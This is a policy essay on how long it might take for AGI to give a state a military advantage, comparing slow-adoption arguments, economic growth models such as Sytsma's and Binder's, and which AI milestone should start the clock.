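Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known case for slow adoption in the civilian economy. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they argue that inventing AI methods, developing useful products and adopting those products each have their own speed limit. They say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because people would still have to build products and change how organisations work.

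Progress is slowest where mistakes do serious harm. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, but they took more than two decades to develop because developers had to expand road trials slowly for safety. A combat drone would probably be more like the car. Its developers can simulate many flights, but they cannot be sure that the simulated enemy behaves like a real one.

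Tests can also mislead. Narayanan and Kapoor describe a tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that seemed accurate when its developer tested it but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so it relied partly on someone already having spotted the illness. An automated targeting system could pass its trials for an equally bad reason, so armies have reason to test slowly.

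They also distinguish having AI from using it much. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but its use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. The share has probably risen since, but the distinction still matters when a defence ministry reports how many of its staff have access to a model.

In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), Narayanan adds a final stage called adaptation, in which organisations restructure around the technology. He says this takes decades and has not really started, even in software engineering, where people adopted AI early. But he now says the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI that recursively improves itself. This is more cautious than the 2025 claim that the speed of progress in methods would not matter. He still denies that any laboratory milestone would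 suddenly put everyone out of work.

Evidence from software engineering gives his view some support. In a note on Anthropic's measurements of automated AI research, Narayanan observes that AI now writes almost all the code at many companies. These companies release software moderately faster, but they still need engineers, and it is unclear how much users have benefited. If armed forces follow this pattern, AI could do most of a headquarters' staff work without making the army much better at fighting.

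In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan make an important exception for attackers, who they say can cause harm without going through slow organisational adoption. A small cyber unit could therefore use a new model long before the rest of its armed forces had reorganised.

### Whether AGI could install itself

The main reply to these historical comparisons is that earlier technologies could not help people adopt them. A motor could not redesign the factory around it or train the electricians, but AGI might shorten its own adoption lag by writing the software that connects old equipment, preparing training courses and rehearsing new tactics in simulation.

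In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, which produced AI 2027, expects AI to enter a loop of self-improvement within 2 to 10 years. It thinks the resulting systems would be capable enough to make Narayanan and Kapoor's assumptions about AI's limits irrelevant. Even if that forecast is right, someone would still have to give those systems access to secret networks and permission to change how an army works. Narayanan and Kapoor also point out that much of what an organisation knows is not written down, so an AI could not learn it just by reading files.

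A shortage of electricians slowed the adoption of naval radio, and AGI might end a similar shortage of skills almost at once. Officers' fear of losing authority also slowed adoption, and a system that can make command decisions could provoke even more resistance. But governments can overrule officers. It took the First World War, several acts of Congress and orders from President Wilson to make the US Navy fully accept radio, and a government that feared imminent defeat might act sooner.

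How far the reply supports a shorter L depends on how much of the old lag came from missing skills and knowledge rather than from institutions and physical production. *Engines of Power* shows that skills and institutions both mattered for electricity, but does not measure how much of the lag each caused.

### Evidence that would count against this view

Some armed forces are already adopting AI quickly. Sullivan (2026), a law professor at West Point, notes in *Military AI as 'Abnormal' Technology* that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves treat military AI as an exception to their framework. Sullivan argues that military competition rewards early use, while taxpayers and civilians bear many of the consequences of failure. The Pentagon's AI strategy threatens the funding of exercises that do not make meaningful use of AI, which gives officers a reason to accept the technology. A Ukrainian programme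 lets foreign companies test weapons in combat without waiting months for permits. According to Sullivan, AI tools helped Israel increase the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day.

This is strong evidence that armed forces can insert AI into particular tasks within a few years, but weaker evidence that they can transform themselves that quickly. Identifying more targets does not produce more aircraft or show that the targets were correct, and Sullivan says that outsiders cannot determine how well the Israeli tools perform. Israel was also using them against Hamas, not a rival great power.

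Stronger evidence against the slow view would be a large armed force that reorganised whole branches around AI within about five years and then outperformed a capable opponent, in war or in realistic exercises. It would also weaken the view if the time between a new model's release and its use by trained units kept falling because AI was doing more of the integration and training. Evidence might come earlier from software engineering, where companies that restructured completely within a few years would undermine Narayanan's claim that adaptation takes decades. If countries with weak AI industries used the technology as well as the leaders did, that would contradict Ding and Dafoe's account of who benefits.

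A cyberattack that disabled a great power's forces could shift the military balance even if the slow view is right about how long armies take to reorganise.

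## The view that economic growth decides, over about a decade

Ding and Dafoe expect AI to strengthen civilian industry as well as armed forces. Some economists and AI researchers think the effect on industry will matter most. They argue that the first state with AGI could grow so much faster than its rival that it would eventually produce more of everything, including weapons. This would take years of rapid growth, but it would not require a wonder weapon or an army that was unusually good at adopting AI.

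### When a lead grows instead of fading

Technological leads usually shrink as rivals copy them. In the RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma (2026) works out when a lead in AGI would grow instead. The report models two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks four gaps between them. The technology gap is how much better the leader's AI is, and the deployment gap is how much more its economy uses AI. The hardware gap covers the chips, data centres and power that run the AI, and the capital gap covers all other equipment and buildings.

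Sytsma measures the gaps as logarithms, so zero means parity and 0.1 means that the leader is about 10 percent ahead. When hardware is plentiful, the gap in income is a weighted sum:

income gap = 0.3 × capital gap + 0.7 × (technology gap + deployment gap)

The gaps also affect one another. Better AI can do more jobs, so the leader uses it more widely. Wider use gives developers experience that helps them improve the AI. The leader also spends its extra income on hardware to run more AI. The follower narrows the gaps by copying the leader's methods, adopting AI itself and building its own data centres.

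Whether the lead grows depends on which of these effects is stronger. In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly to higher productivity. Once the leader's head start is over, two equations then describe the race:

yearly change in technology gap = (λx × technology gap) + (β × deployment gap)

yearly change in deployment gap = (ρ × technology gap) + (λz × deployment gap)

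- λx is the rate at which the technology gap changes by itself. It is negative if the follower catches up by copying, and positive if better AI helps the leader to improve its AI faster.
- λz is the corresponding rate for the deployment gap, which Sytsma assumes is always negative.
- β is how strongly wider use improves the technology.
- ρ is how strongly better technology widens use.

Even if both gaps would fade by themselves, the lead grows when

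βρ > λxλz

The left side is the strength of the loop between technology and use. The right side is the strength of the fading, and it is positive because it is the product of two negative numbers.

In one of Sytsma's illustrations, λx and λz are both −0.2, and β and ρ are both 0.9. The loop's strength is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and the fading is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the lead should grow. To check, suppose the leader is 10 percent ahead in both technology and deployment. Copying shrinks the technology gap by 0.02 a year, and wider use adds 0.09, so the gap grows by 0.07 a year at first, then faster as both gaps widen. If β and ρ were 0.1, the loop's strength would be 0.01. Copying would still shrink the gap by 0.02 a year, but wider use would add only 0.01, so the lead would slowly disappear.

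In the model, a temporary lead becomes permanent if the loop is stronger than the fading, regardless of how long the head start was. The lead then keeps growing even after its original cause has gone. If fading is stronger, even a long head start eventually disappears.

Scarce hardware can stop the lead from growing indefinitely by limiting how much AI the leader can use. In another of Sytsma's illustrations, βρ is 0.08 and λxλz is 0.0225, so the lead would keep growing if hardware were plentiful, but it stays within bounds when hardware is scarce. Scarcity can also help the leader if its higher income lets it buy chips and build data centres much faster than the follower can. The follower then stays short of hardware and falls further behind.

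### What the simulations show

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with values drawn at random. The leader had a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. Investment responded quickly to higher productivity in half of the simulations and slowly in the other half. Each percentage below comes from 500 simulations.

| Head start | Lead fades: fast investment | Lead fades: slow investment | Hundredfold income gap by year 20: fast investment | Hundredfold income gap by year 20: slow investment |
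|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20% | 22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 21% | 20% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 22% | 20% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start hardly changed how often the lead faded, but it made a hundredfold gap more common. In the remaining runs, the lead was growing but had not reached a hundredfold by year 20, and the leader's income averaged only about 1.3 times the follower's, which would be a modest basis for military dominance.

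Of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96 percent had self-reinforcing AI progress (a positive λx). These runs took about ten years on average, though some took as little as three, according to Sytsma's shorter essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*. The other 82 runs reached the gap without self-reinforcing progress, nearly all through investment in hardware, and took about 14.5 years.

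These percentages depend on the ranges Sytsma chose for the parameters, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma drew λx evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, which made about 62 percent of the draws positive. With the ranges chosen for the other parameters, a positive λx always makes the lead grow. About 78 percent of the runs with a positive λx must have reached a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 percent of the rest. If only a tenth of the draws had been positive, about 13 percent of all runs would have reached that gap, instead of 51 percent. Someone who doubts that AI progress will reinforce itself in this way can therefore accept the model and still think a hundredfold gap unlikely.

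The ranges for β and ρ run from zero to one because there is no evidence to narrow them. The top of the range for λx depends on assuming that a quarter of the speed-up from automating AI research would last as a lead over the follower. Sytsma presents the results as a description of how such a race could behave, not as a forecast.

The model also leaves out much of what could slow a leader down. Sytsma assumes that AGI can replace any human worker, works reliably and stays under control. The model has no allies, third countries or wars. The follower catches up at the same rate however far behind it falls, although a larger gap would give it more to copy. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead would eventually stop growing, but only once it was very large.

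Sytsma also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times richer. Strong restrictions on the leader's chips, supply chains and expansion prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 percent of the cases without self-reinforcing AI progress, but in only about 12 percent of the cases with it. Weaker action taken earlier often worked better than stronger action taken later. But Sytsma models these policies by changing parameters directly, so the model doesn't show how a country with a fifth of its rival's income could impose them.

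### Robots that build robots

A hundredfold income gap within 20 years would require the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower. No large economy has ever grown that fast. The main reason to take such a gap seriously is that AGI might remove the need for human workers in factories. Robots could then build more robots and factories, and physical production would grow very fast. Researchers call this an industrial explosion.

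Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, estimates how fast industry could grow after AGI without any other new technology. He uses the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. Aluminium smelters, for example, need electricity, ore and machining. Binder replaces the workers in these industries with robots and computer chips, and calculates how quickly the industries could produce a second copy of themselves. He finds that it would take about a year, or somewhat under two years with construction delays.

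Today's economy grows far more slowly than an automated one could, because new factories need human workers, who can't be manufactured. Americans also consume about four-fifths of what they produce, while an automated economy could reinvest much more. In Binder's example, a $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of someone paid $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks.

But the yearly doubling applies to the automated part of the economy, which would start very small. If it began at a thousandth of the size of the whole economy, it would need ten doublings to match it. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the series of posts behind his essay, Binder estimates that the whole economy would first double in about five years if the country invested 13 percent of its GDP in the automated sector, and in about twelve if it invested 0.1 percent. The 13 percent is roughly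 all that the country now spends on physical capital.

Current production gives a rough check. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up?* estimates how many robots the world made in 2025 and how fast output was growing:

| Type of robot | Made in 2025 | Time for production to double |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arm | 570,000 | 8 years |

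The humanoid figure is the least reliable guide because production started from almost nothing. Robotic arms already work in factories, and their production was growing slowly. Epoch AI also looked at surges in demand, such as mobilisation in the Second World War and drone production after the invasion of Ukraine, and found that production grew 1.4 to 2.2 times as fast as before in the most comparable cases. Even at 2.2 times its current growth rate, robotic arm production would take more than three and a half years to double. Binder could reply that demand for robotic arms is low because somebody has to program their movements in advance, and that AGI would change this. Human engineers and managers also ran production in the historical cases, so those cases cannot show how much AGI would help.

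Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, considers even faster growth. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill describe an industrial explosion in which AI first directs human workers, robots then build more robots without human help, and machines finally assemble products atom by atom. They discuss doubling times as short as a week. Binder notes in the first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* that his figure of about a year for the robot stage agrees with an earlier Forethought estimate by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar.

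The faster estimates are much more speculative. In *The Industrial Explosion*, Davidson and Hadshar took the speed at which living things reproduce as an upper limit. One reader objected that evolution need not have found the fastest possible design. Another suggested that the article underestimated the first stage, because the best workers may be many times better than the average and AI could teach everyone to work like them. Both objections imply faster growth, but neither is evidence that anyone could build such machines soon.

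### What could slow an industrial explosion

Binder does not expect natural resources to prevent rapid growth. Mining is only about 1 percent of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold. A country that gave up fossil fuels could use solar panels, batteries and nuclear power, but its economy would take closer to two years to double. A few jobs that only people can do would not stop growth straight away either. If people had to do one task in 20, workers freed from the other 19 could move to it, and production could grow 20-fold before labour ran short.

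Chips are a more serious concern. A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* had expected advanced chip production to be the main bottleneck, though one that would still allow fairly fast growth. Binder finds that even a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely affect the growth rate. This addresses cost, but a country willing to pay ten times the price might still have to wait for a chip factory to be built.

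Other critics question the theory. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* accepts that AI will greatly speed up science and technology, but disputes growth models in which output rises in proportion to capital. Sytsma's model is similar in that AI workers never become less useful as their number rises. In a 2021 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), Davidson considered the objection that no part of the economy has yet shown explosive growth. He replied that growth has sped up greatly over history, and that 120 years of steady growth is too short a period to rule out another acceleration.

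Binder argues that a few years of slow adoption hardly matter when nobody knows whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for the date of an industrial explosion, but not for the military lag, L, which starts only when AGI exists. If L would otherwise be ten years, a five-year delay in adoption extends it to fifteen.

He also expects governments to find it hard to forbid an industrial explosion, because any country that allowed one would become much richer and stronger than those that did not. A government could still slow it down, for example by refusing permits for power stations, and rivals might do the same for their own reasons. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, commented that Binder's analyses show that an industrial explosion is possible but give very little indication of how likely it is. This seems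 right, because the tables are good evidence of what factories need but cannot show how soon AI will be able to run them or whether governments will let it.

### Outgrowing a rival

Fast growth alone does not let one state leave another behind. If two economies of equal size start doubling every year at different times, the ratio of their production is fixed once both are growing, for as long as both keep doubling at that pace. Binder points out that a two-year lead means four times the production. By the same arithmetic, a six-month lead means only 1.4 times.

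Leads of a few months produce much larger gaps in Sytsma's model because being ahead can make the leader grow faster than the follower. Davidson, whom Sytsma cites, similarly argues that differences in growth could produce dominance through economic scale alone. The argument depends on growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. Suppose one economy is twice the size of another and both grow at 3 percent a year. The smaller one is about 23 years behind. If both follow the same accelerating path until each doubles every four years, that 23-year lag becomes almost six doublings, and the larger economy is nearly 60 times the size of the smaller.

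This works only if the two economies stay separate. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output. If the other countries had similar AI and traded freely with one another, they would form the larger economy and could outgrow the United States. So a leader would probably need allies, or a large enough lead in AI to raise its share of world output above half.

Trade would also spread the technology. An American company with the best AI would have good reason to sell its services to German factories, which already have machines and skilled workers. Those factories would then build the new robots, and German engineers could study them. Washington could ban such sales, but American companies would lose customers and the American economy would grow more slowly, at least at first.

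How fast a follower could copy the leader's products depends largely on the follower's own AI. If only the leader had superhuman AI, foreign engineers might need a year to understand a product that would be obsolete within months. If the follower's AI were nearly as good, it could speed up copying about as much as the leader's AI sped up invention. The follower would also start with a finished product to take apart.

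The country that reaches AGI first might not grow fastest. Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still win the race to industrial dominance. Sytsma writes that China's record of building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale could help it gain an advantage without the best models. The United States could therefore reach AGI in 2030 and China could still have a military advantage by 2040.

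### How income becomes military power

A large economic lead is not in itself a military one. Sytsma explicitly does not equate a decisive economic advantage with coercive dominance, and leaves open whether it would lead to military power. Binder, by contrast, argues that military power still rests on industrial capacity, and that an automated economy could outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon and would need ever fewer soldiers to use them.

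A conventional military advantage would probably require far less than a hundredfold gap. The table below shows what share of its income a rival would have to spend to match the military budget of a leader that spends 3 percent of its own. The dates assume that the two economies start at the same size and that the gap widens at a steady rate, reaching a hundredfold after 20 years.

| Leader's income compared with rival's | Years to reach this gap | Share of rival's income needed to match the leader |
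|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 3 | 6% |
| 5 times | 7 | 15% |
| 10 times | 10 | 30% |
| 100 times | 20 | 300% |

A determined rival could match the military spending of a leader with twice its income. If the leader had ten times its income, the rival would need something like a war economy in peacetime, and at a hundred times it could not keep up. If a gap of about ten times is enough, the leader gains the advantage in half the time that a hundredfold gap would take. It could also gain the advantage sooner by spending more than 3 percent of its income on its military.

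However, equal spending does not mean equal forces. A rival that only wants to defend itself may need to spend much less than an attacker. What the leader's economy produces also matters. Sytsma's model has a single good, so a dollar of software counts the same as a dollar of artillery shells. A country could become very rich by selling AI services and still lack the factories to win a long war. Binder therefore measures physical output, which is a better guide than GDP to how many weapons a country could make.

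Armed forces also change more slowly than income because they consist largely of equipment bought in earlier years. An army that has 100 units of equipment and loses a tenth of it each year must buy 10 units a year to stay the same size. If it buys 20 units a year instead, it will have about 141 units after five years. If it buys 100 units a year, it will have 190 after one. A modest economic lead therefore takes years to add much to an army's equipment, but a very large one could do so almost as soon as the factories were ready.

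The leader also has to choose between growth and weapons. Binder estimates that an automated economy that reinvests only half its output takes 20 months to double instead of 12. Arming early gives the leader stronger forces sooner but a smaller economy later. If it waits, it could eventually build far stronger forces, but its rival would see the gap opening and might attack while it still had a chance.

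A rough calculation shows how a lag of about a decade could arise. Suppose two equal economies get AGI in 2030 and 2032, and each takes five years to double its output and then doubles it every year. By 2037 the leader produces eight times as much as it did in 2030 and the follower twice as much, so the leader has four times the follower's output. If the leader needs three more years to make weapons and train people to use them, M is 2040 and L is ten years. With slower investment, the first doubling alone could take twelve years. If the lead in AI were only six months, the leader would never have more than about 1.4 times the follower's output, and there might be no military date.

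Nuclear weapons could stop higher income from giving a country any more power over its rivals. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's and perhaps a thousand times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States cannot impose its will on either without risking unacceptable losses. A nuclear-armed state needs only enough warheads that some would survive an attack and reach their targets, and that number does not rise just because its rival gets richer. A hundredfold income gap might therefore give the richer country conventional dominance but not a decisive military advantage, unless it could use its wealth to find or intercept nearly all of those weapons.

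## Which AI milestone should start the clock

The three views of the military lag start the clock at different events. The rapid dominance view starts it at automated AI research or superintelligence, the slow adoption view at the deep learning breakthroughs of the early 2010s, and the economic growth view at an AGI that can replace nearly any worker. Much of their disagreement about the length of the lag comes from this choice.

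Suppose AI takes over AI research in 2029, can do nearly all office work (AGI) by 2031, becomes superintelligent in 2033 and gives one country a military advantage in 2036. The lag before the military advantage is then seven years from automated research, five from AGI, three from superintelligence and about 24 from the start of deep learning around 2012. Four people could agree on all of these dates and still give four different lags, because each counts from a different milestone.

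Combining a milestone date (A) from one forecast with a lag (L) from another causes errors if the two forecasts use different milestones. In AI 2027, one to two years pass between superintelligence and transformed armed forces. Adding that lag to a forecast of AGI in 2028 gives a military date of 2029 or 2030. But if superintelligence came five years after AGI, the correct date would be 2034 or 2035.

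### The candidates

*Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI*, a RAND Europe report by Negele, Juijn and colleagues (2025), sorts the events that people call AGI into four groups. AI might match people at AI research, at the desk-based part of all science, at all cognitive work, or at all work including physical work. The table below adds automated coding, general-purpose robots and superintelligence.

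| Milestone | Definition | Military activity it would make possible |
|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | AI that does a skilled programmer's work with little supervision | Connecting old systems, updating drone software in wartime, searching code for flaws |
| Automated AI researcher | AI that plans, runs and interprets AI experiments as well as the best people | None directly, but better AI arrives sooner |
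| AGI for remote work | AI that can do nearly any job a person can do on a computer | Intelligence analysis, planning, logistics, procurement |
| AI that can run weapons research | AI that forms theories, designs weapons and plans tests, while people do the physical work | New weapons, sensors and countermeasures |
| Capable general-purpose robots | Robots that can learn most manual jobs in unfamiliar places | Arms production, repair, resupply and perhaps combat |
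| Full automation of labour | Machines that can do every job better and more cheaply than people | War production without workers, and forces with few soldiers |
| Superintelligence | AI far better than the best people at nearly every cognitive task | Possibly a disabling cyberattack, or weapons decades ahead of a rival's |

Negele and colleagues think AI could reach their four groups in the order given, because progress is fastest where data is plentiful and success is easy to check. AI research has both advantages, since its experiment logs are machine-readable and tests can show whether a new model is better. They also think AI might make Nobel-level discoveries before it can reliably do ordinary office work, which depends on knowledge that nobody has written down. In that case, AI could design a missile before it could do the office work needed to buy one, and remote-work AGI would come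 too late to serve as a warning of new weapons.

Existing definitions of AGI fall in different rows of the table. OpenAI's refers to most economically valuable work, which arguably includes manual labour. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review backed by 30 governments, describes AGI in terms of cognitive tasks only. *AGI*, a paper on definitions from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, quotes a 1997 definition from the field of international security. That definition required systems to be "usable in essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" that would otherwise need human intelligence. It is closer to what a defence planner wants to know than most later definitions, although armies can take a long time to adopt a usable system.

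### Forecasts by milestone

The forecasts below come from several sources. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. The research group AI Impacts surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and Epoch AI reviewed forecasts of transformative AI the same year. Negele and colleagues summarise the results of both the survey and the review.

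| Source | Event | Forecast | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027 (2025) | Superintelligence | Early 2028 | One detailed scenario |
| AI Futures Project (2025) | AI enters a loop of self-improvement | Within 2 to 10 years | None stated |
| Negele and colleagues (2025), using METR's data | AI completes month-long software tasks half the time | 2031 | Task length keeps doubling every seven months |
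| Metaculus (July 2026) | "Weakly general" AI, with no robotics | August 2028 | About 1,800 forecasters |
| Metaculus (July 2026) | First general AI system, including robotics | October 2032 | About 1,900 forecasters |
| Negele and colleagues (2025) | AI matches people at most economically useful cognitive work | 2030 to 2040, perhaps earlier | A plausible window, with no claim that AGI is likely within it |
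| AI Impacts (2023) | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 25% by the early 2030s, 50% by the 2040s | Respondents' answers were inconsistent |
| Forecasting Research Institute (June 2026) | AI beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) | Assumes AGI arrives before 2100 |
| Epoch AI (2023) | Transformative AI | Mid-2040s from personal judgement, 2080s from formal models | Epoch AI staff chose how much weight each forecast got |

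Newer measurements point to a date earlier than 2031 for month-long software tasks. In May 2026 METR estimated that the longest tasks one Anthropic model could handle were 16 hours or more. A month of work is about 160 hours, which is a little over three doublings from there. At seven months per doubling, AI would reach that length in early 2028. At four months per doubling, the rate the UK's AI Security Institute found in 2026 for tasks that AI completes 80 percent of the time, it would get there around spring 2027. METR warns that its tests are unreliable beyond 16 hours, so both dates are rough. Negele and colleagues say only that the ability to do month-long tasks would "perhaps" be enough to automate much of AI research.

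Someone who predicts AGI by 2028 and someone who predicts it by 2050 could both be right if they define AGI differently. Suppose AI overtakes good professionals in 60 of 100 office occupations by 2028, in 90 by 2035 and in the last one in 2050. If AGI means most occupations, it arrives in 2028. If it means every occupation, as in the Forecasting Research Institute's question, it doesn't arrive until AI overtakes professionals in the hardest one, in 2050.

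They may also have different levels of confidence in mind. In late 2024, Metaculus users gave the first general AI system a 25 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2031, so two speakers could have quoted different years from the same forecast. The institute's experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 80 percent, with 2050 as the median date if it does arrive before 2100, which implies only about a 40 percent chance by 2050. They were also estimating when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which could be some time after it arrives.

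Differing definitions explain only part of the disagreement. In Epoch AI's review, forecasts based on judgement were about 40 years apart from those based on formal models for the same event. The heads of leading AI companies have spoken of two to five years. They benefit from sounding optimistic, but they also see new models before anyone else, and Negele and colleagues note that they were comparatively accurate about earlier jumps in capability. A defence planner therefore has to ask a forecaster both what event the date refers to and why they expect it then.

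### Choosing a starting point

Outsiders should be able to recognise a good milestone when it happens. There should be few other steps between the milestone and the military effect, and the lag between them should be about the same length in most plausible futures. The invented futures below show why a consistent lag matters.

| Event | Future 1 | Future 2 | Future 3 | Lag from this event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
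| Automated coder | 2028 | 2028 | 2029 | 7 to 16 years |
| AI that can run weapons research | 2030 | 2034 | 2040 | 5 to 6 years |
| Full automation of labour | 2037 | 2045 | 2043 | −5 to 2 years |
| Military advantage | 2035 | 2040 | 2045 | |

Starting the clock at weapons research moves most of the uncertainty out of L and into A, so the military date is no more certain today but becomes easier to predict once the milestone arrives. A planner who saw an automated coder in 2028 could not tell whether the advantage would come in 2035 or 2040, but one who saw AI running weapons research in 2034 could expect it in about 2040. The planner could also estimate a lag of five or six years from records of how long weapons take to test and build, without predicting AI progress.

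The automated coder milestone is easy to observe but far from the military effect. In 2025 Anthropic claimed that its AI had written 80 percent of the code for its coding tool, Claude Code. No country gained a military advantage from that, and most of the other milestones in the first table might still have to come before such a tool makes an army stronger.

An automated AI researcher would be harder to observe, since it would probably appear inside a company. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* offers a measurable version of this milestone, the first AI system that speeds up AI research tenfold. The developer could check whether its system had reached that figure, but outsiders might have to trust the developer. The lag from this point would vary a great deal because it includes the whole of takeoff, and it would also depend on who owned the system. In the paper's three-hour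 workshop, six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy estimated the probability that a project led by the US government would build and acquire the system. Their central estimate was 34 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 11 to 61 percent. A government that owned the system could start adapting it for its armed forces at once, whereas a government that did not own it would first have to negotiate with the company or compel it to cooperate.

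Remote-work AGI is what people most often mean by AGI, but it is a mediocre milestone for starting the clock. Negele and colleagues suggest that experts could keep arguing about whether AGI has arrived until AI is broadly superhuman. Its military effect is also indirect. It would let headquarters do much more staff work at low cost, but ships, drones and ammunition stocks would stay as they were. How quickly those changed would depend on whether the same AI could also do weapons research and run factories.

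Once AI can run weapons research, fewer steps remain before military power shifts, mainly testing, production and training. But outsiders may struggle to tell when this milestone has been reached, because a government would have strong reasons to hide it. They could watch for an unusual number of new prototypes or test flights, though these would appear some time after the milestone. A civilian equivalent might be a better signal. If an AI could run a programme in drug discovery or materials science from the first idea to the final experiment, a defence laboratory could probably get similar work from it.

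General-purpose robots are easier to observe, since companies advertise and sell them. They suit the argument that the leader will outbuild its rival. The milestone should be a robot that can do most jobs in an ordinary factory at a reasonable cost, because one impressive demonstration is weak evidence about production.

Full automation of labour comes too late to start the clock. An army can defeat its rival without automating hairdressers or judges, so the advantage could come years before machines can do every job, which would make L negative. A very demanding definition of AGI, such as AI that beats top professionals in every office occupation, has the same problem because the balance might shift before AI meets it.

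If the clock starts at superintelligence, the time until military power shifts varies widely, since an immediate cyberattack would take far less time than building new weapons. Superintelligence would also be hard to verify, because people would have to judge a system that is better than they are at nearly everything, perhaps including passing tests.

The best milestone depends on how someone expects AI to change the military balance. AI-run weapons research fits if the change comes from new weapons, and capable robots fit if it comes from greater production. For a sudden cyberattack, a test of cyber skill would be better than any of the general milestones.

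### Thresholds in a single domain

Some military changes might need only an AI with one narrow skill. For cyber operations, the milestone could be an AI that breaks into well-defended military networks without human help. For undersea sensing, it could be an AI that reliably picks out a submarine's faint traces from ocean noise, and for autonomous targeting, a drone that finds and attacks the right target after losing contact with its operator. None of these systems would need the broad range of skills expected of AGI, so a military might have one before anyone had AGI.

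Richard Danzig, the former Navy secretary who stressed assimilation, argues for watching such thresholds in ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, a July 2025 interview. He calls AI "spiky", meaning it advances quickly at some tasks and slowly at others, and criticises officials who put off decisions on the grounds that AGI will change everything anyway. When he pushed in the 1990s to vaccinate some troops against anthrax, members of the Joint Staff wanted to wait for a vaccine against every biological threat, which nobody had. The Nobel laureate Joshua Lederberg supported Danzig by calling the idea of such a vaccine a fantasy.

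Danzig considers cyber the leading case. He expects a first-mover advantage that is "significant but perishable". The first mover can repair its own software before anyone attacks it, and can plant backdoors in its rival's systems to deter an attack. Both steps need only software and access, so the lag could be short. But the rival can also find the backdoors and repair its own systems, which would end the advantage.

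Danzig's interviewer, Teddy Collins, who worked at the AI company DeepMind and then in the Biden White House, worried more about officials who thought too small. While helping to write a national security memorandum on AI, he often heard that AI might speed up some well-defined process by 30 percent within 18 months. A list of narrow thresholds could encourage this kind of thinking. It might show when AI could help a targeting officer, but not when the same model could also plan the operation, manage supplies and write new software for the drones. Danzig largely agreed. When the personal computer appeared, his law firm thought it would be great for word processing, and he sees the same mistake in treating AI as an assistant for pilots or analysts.

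Collins also pointed out that one general-purpose model now tends to be good at many tasks, whereas governments used to build a separate system for each. This affects how soon the first threshold is likely to be crossed. Suppose each of the three domains has a 20 percent chance of crossing its threshold by 2030. If they progress independently, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49 percent. If all three depend on the same improvement in general models, the chance is close to 20 percent, and they would cross their thresholds together, around the time of a more general milestone. The actual chance is probably between these two figures, because submarine detection also needs scarce sensor data that a better language model would not provide.

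Reaching a narrow threshold can also matter less than it appears to. A navy that could find every enemy submarine would still need ships, aircraft or missiles close enough to sink them. Narrow thresholds are therefore most useful for specific predictions, such as when one state will be able to disable another's air defences. They are a poor basis for dating a shift in the whole military balance unless the forecaster explains why one capability would be enough.

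### Definitions in government

*Stop Obsessing Over AGI* (2025), an article from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), calls AGI an arbitrary term and argues that US policy should stop fixating on it. The RAND exercises show why governments may find the term hard to avoid. Predd and colleagues ran one scenario, Two Moonshots, six times. In it, participants first learned from US intelligence that China had decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company asked for government support, saying it had crossed a performance threshold that amounted to AGI.

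Participants had to judge whether these claims were true before they could decide what to do. Their recommendations depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a first-mover advantage wanted more aggressive action, even though it would mean bypassing the government's normal procedures. Participants also wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether such an advantage would last. The findings describe discussions and do not measure how many years each definition added to or removed from the time participants thought the government had. They also do not show whether definitions shaped participants' sense of urgency or participants chose definitions that matched the urgency they already felt. Still, in a real crisis, a company's choice of AGI threshold could determine when the government starts counting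 the time it has to respond.

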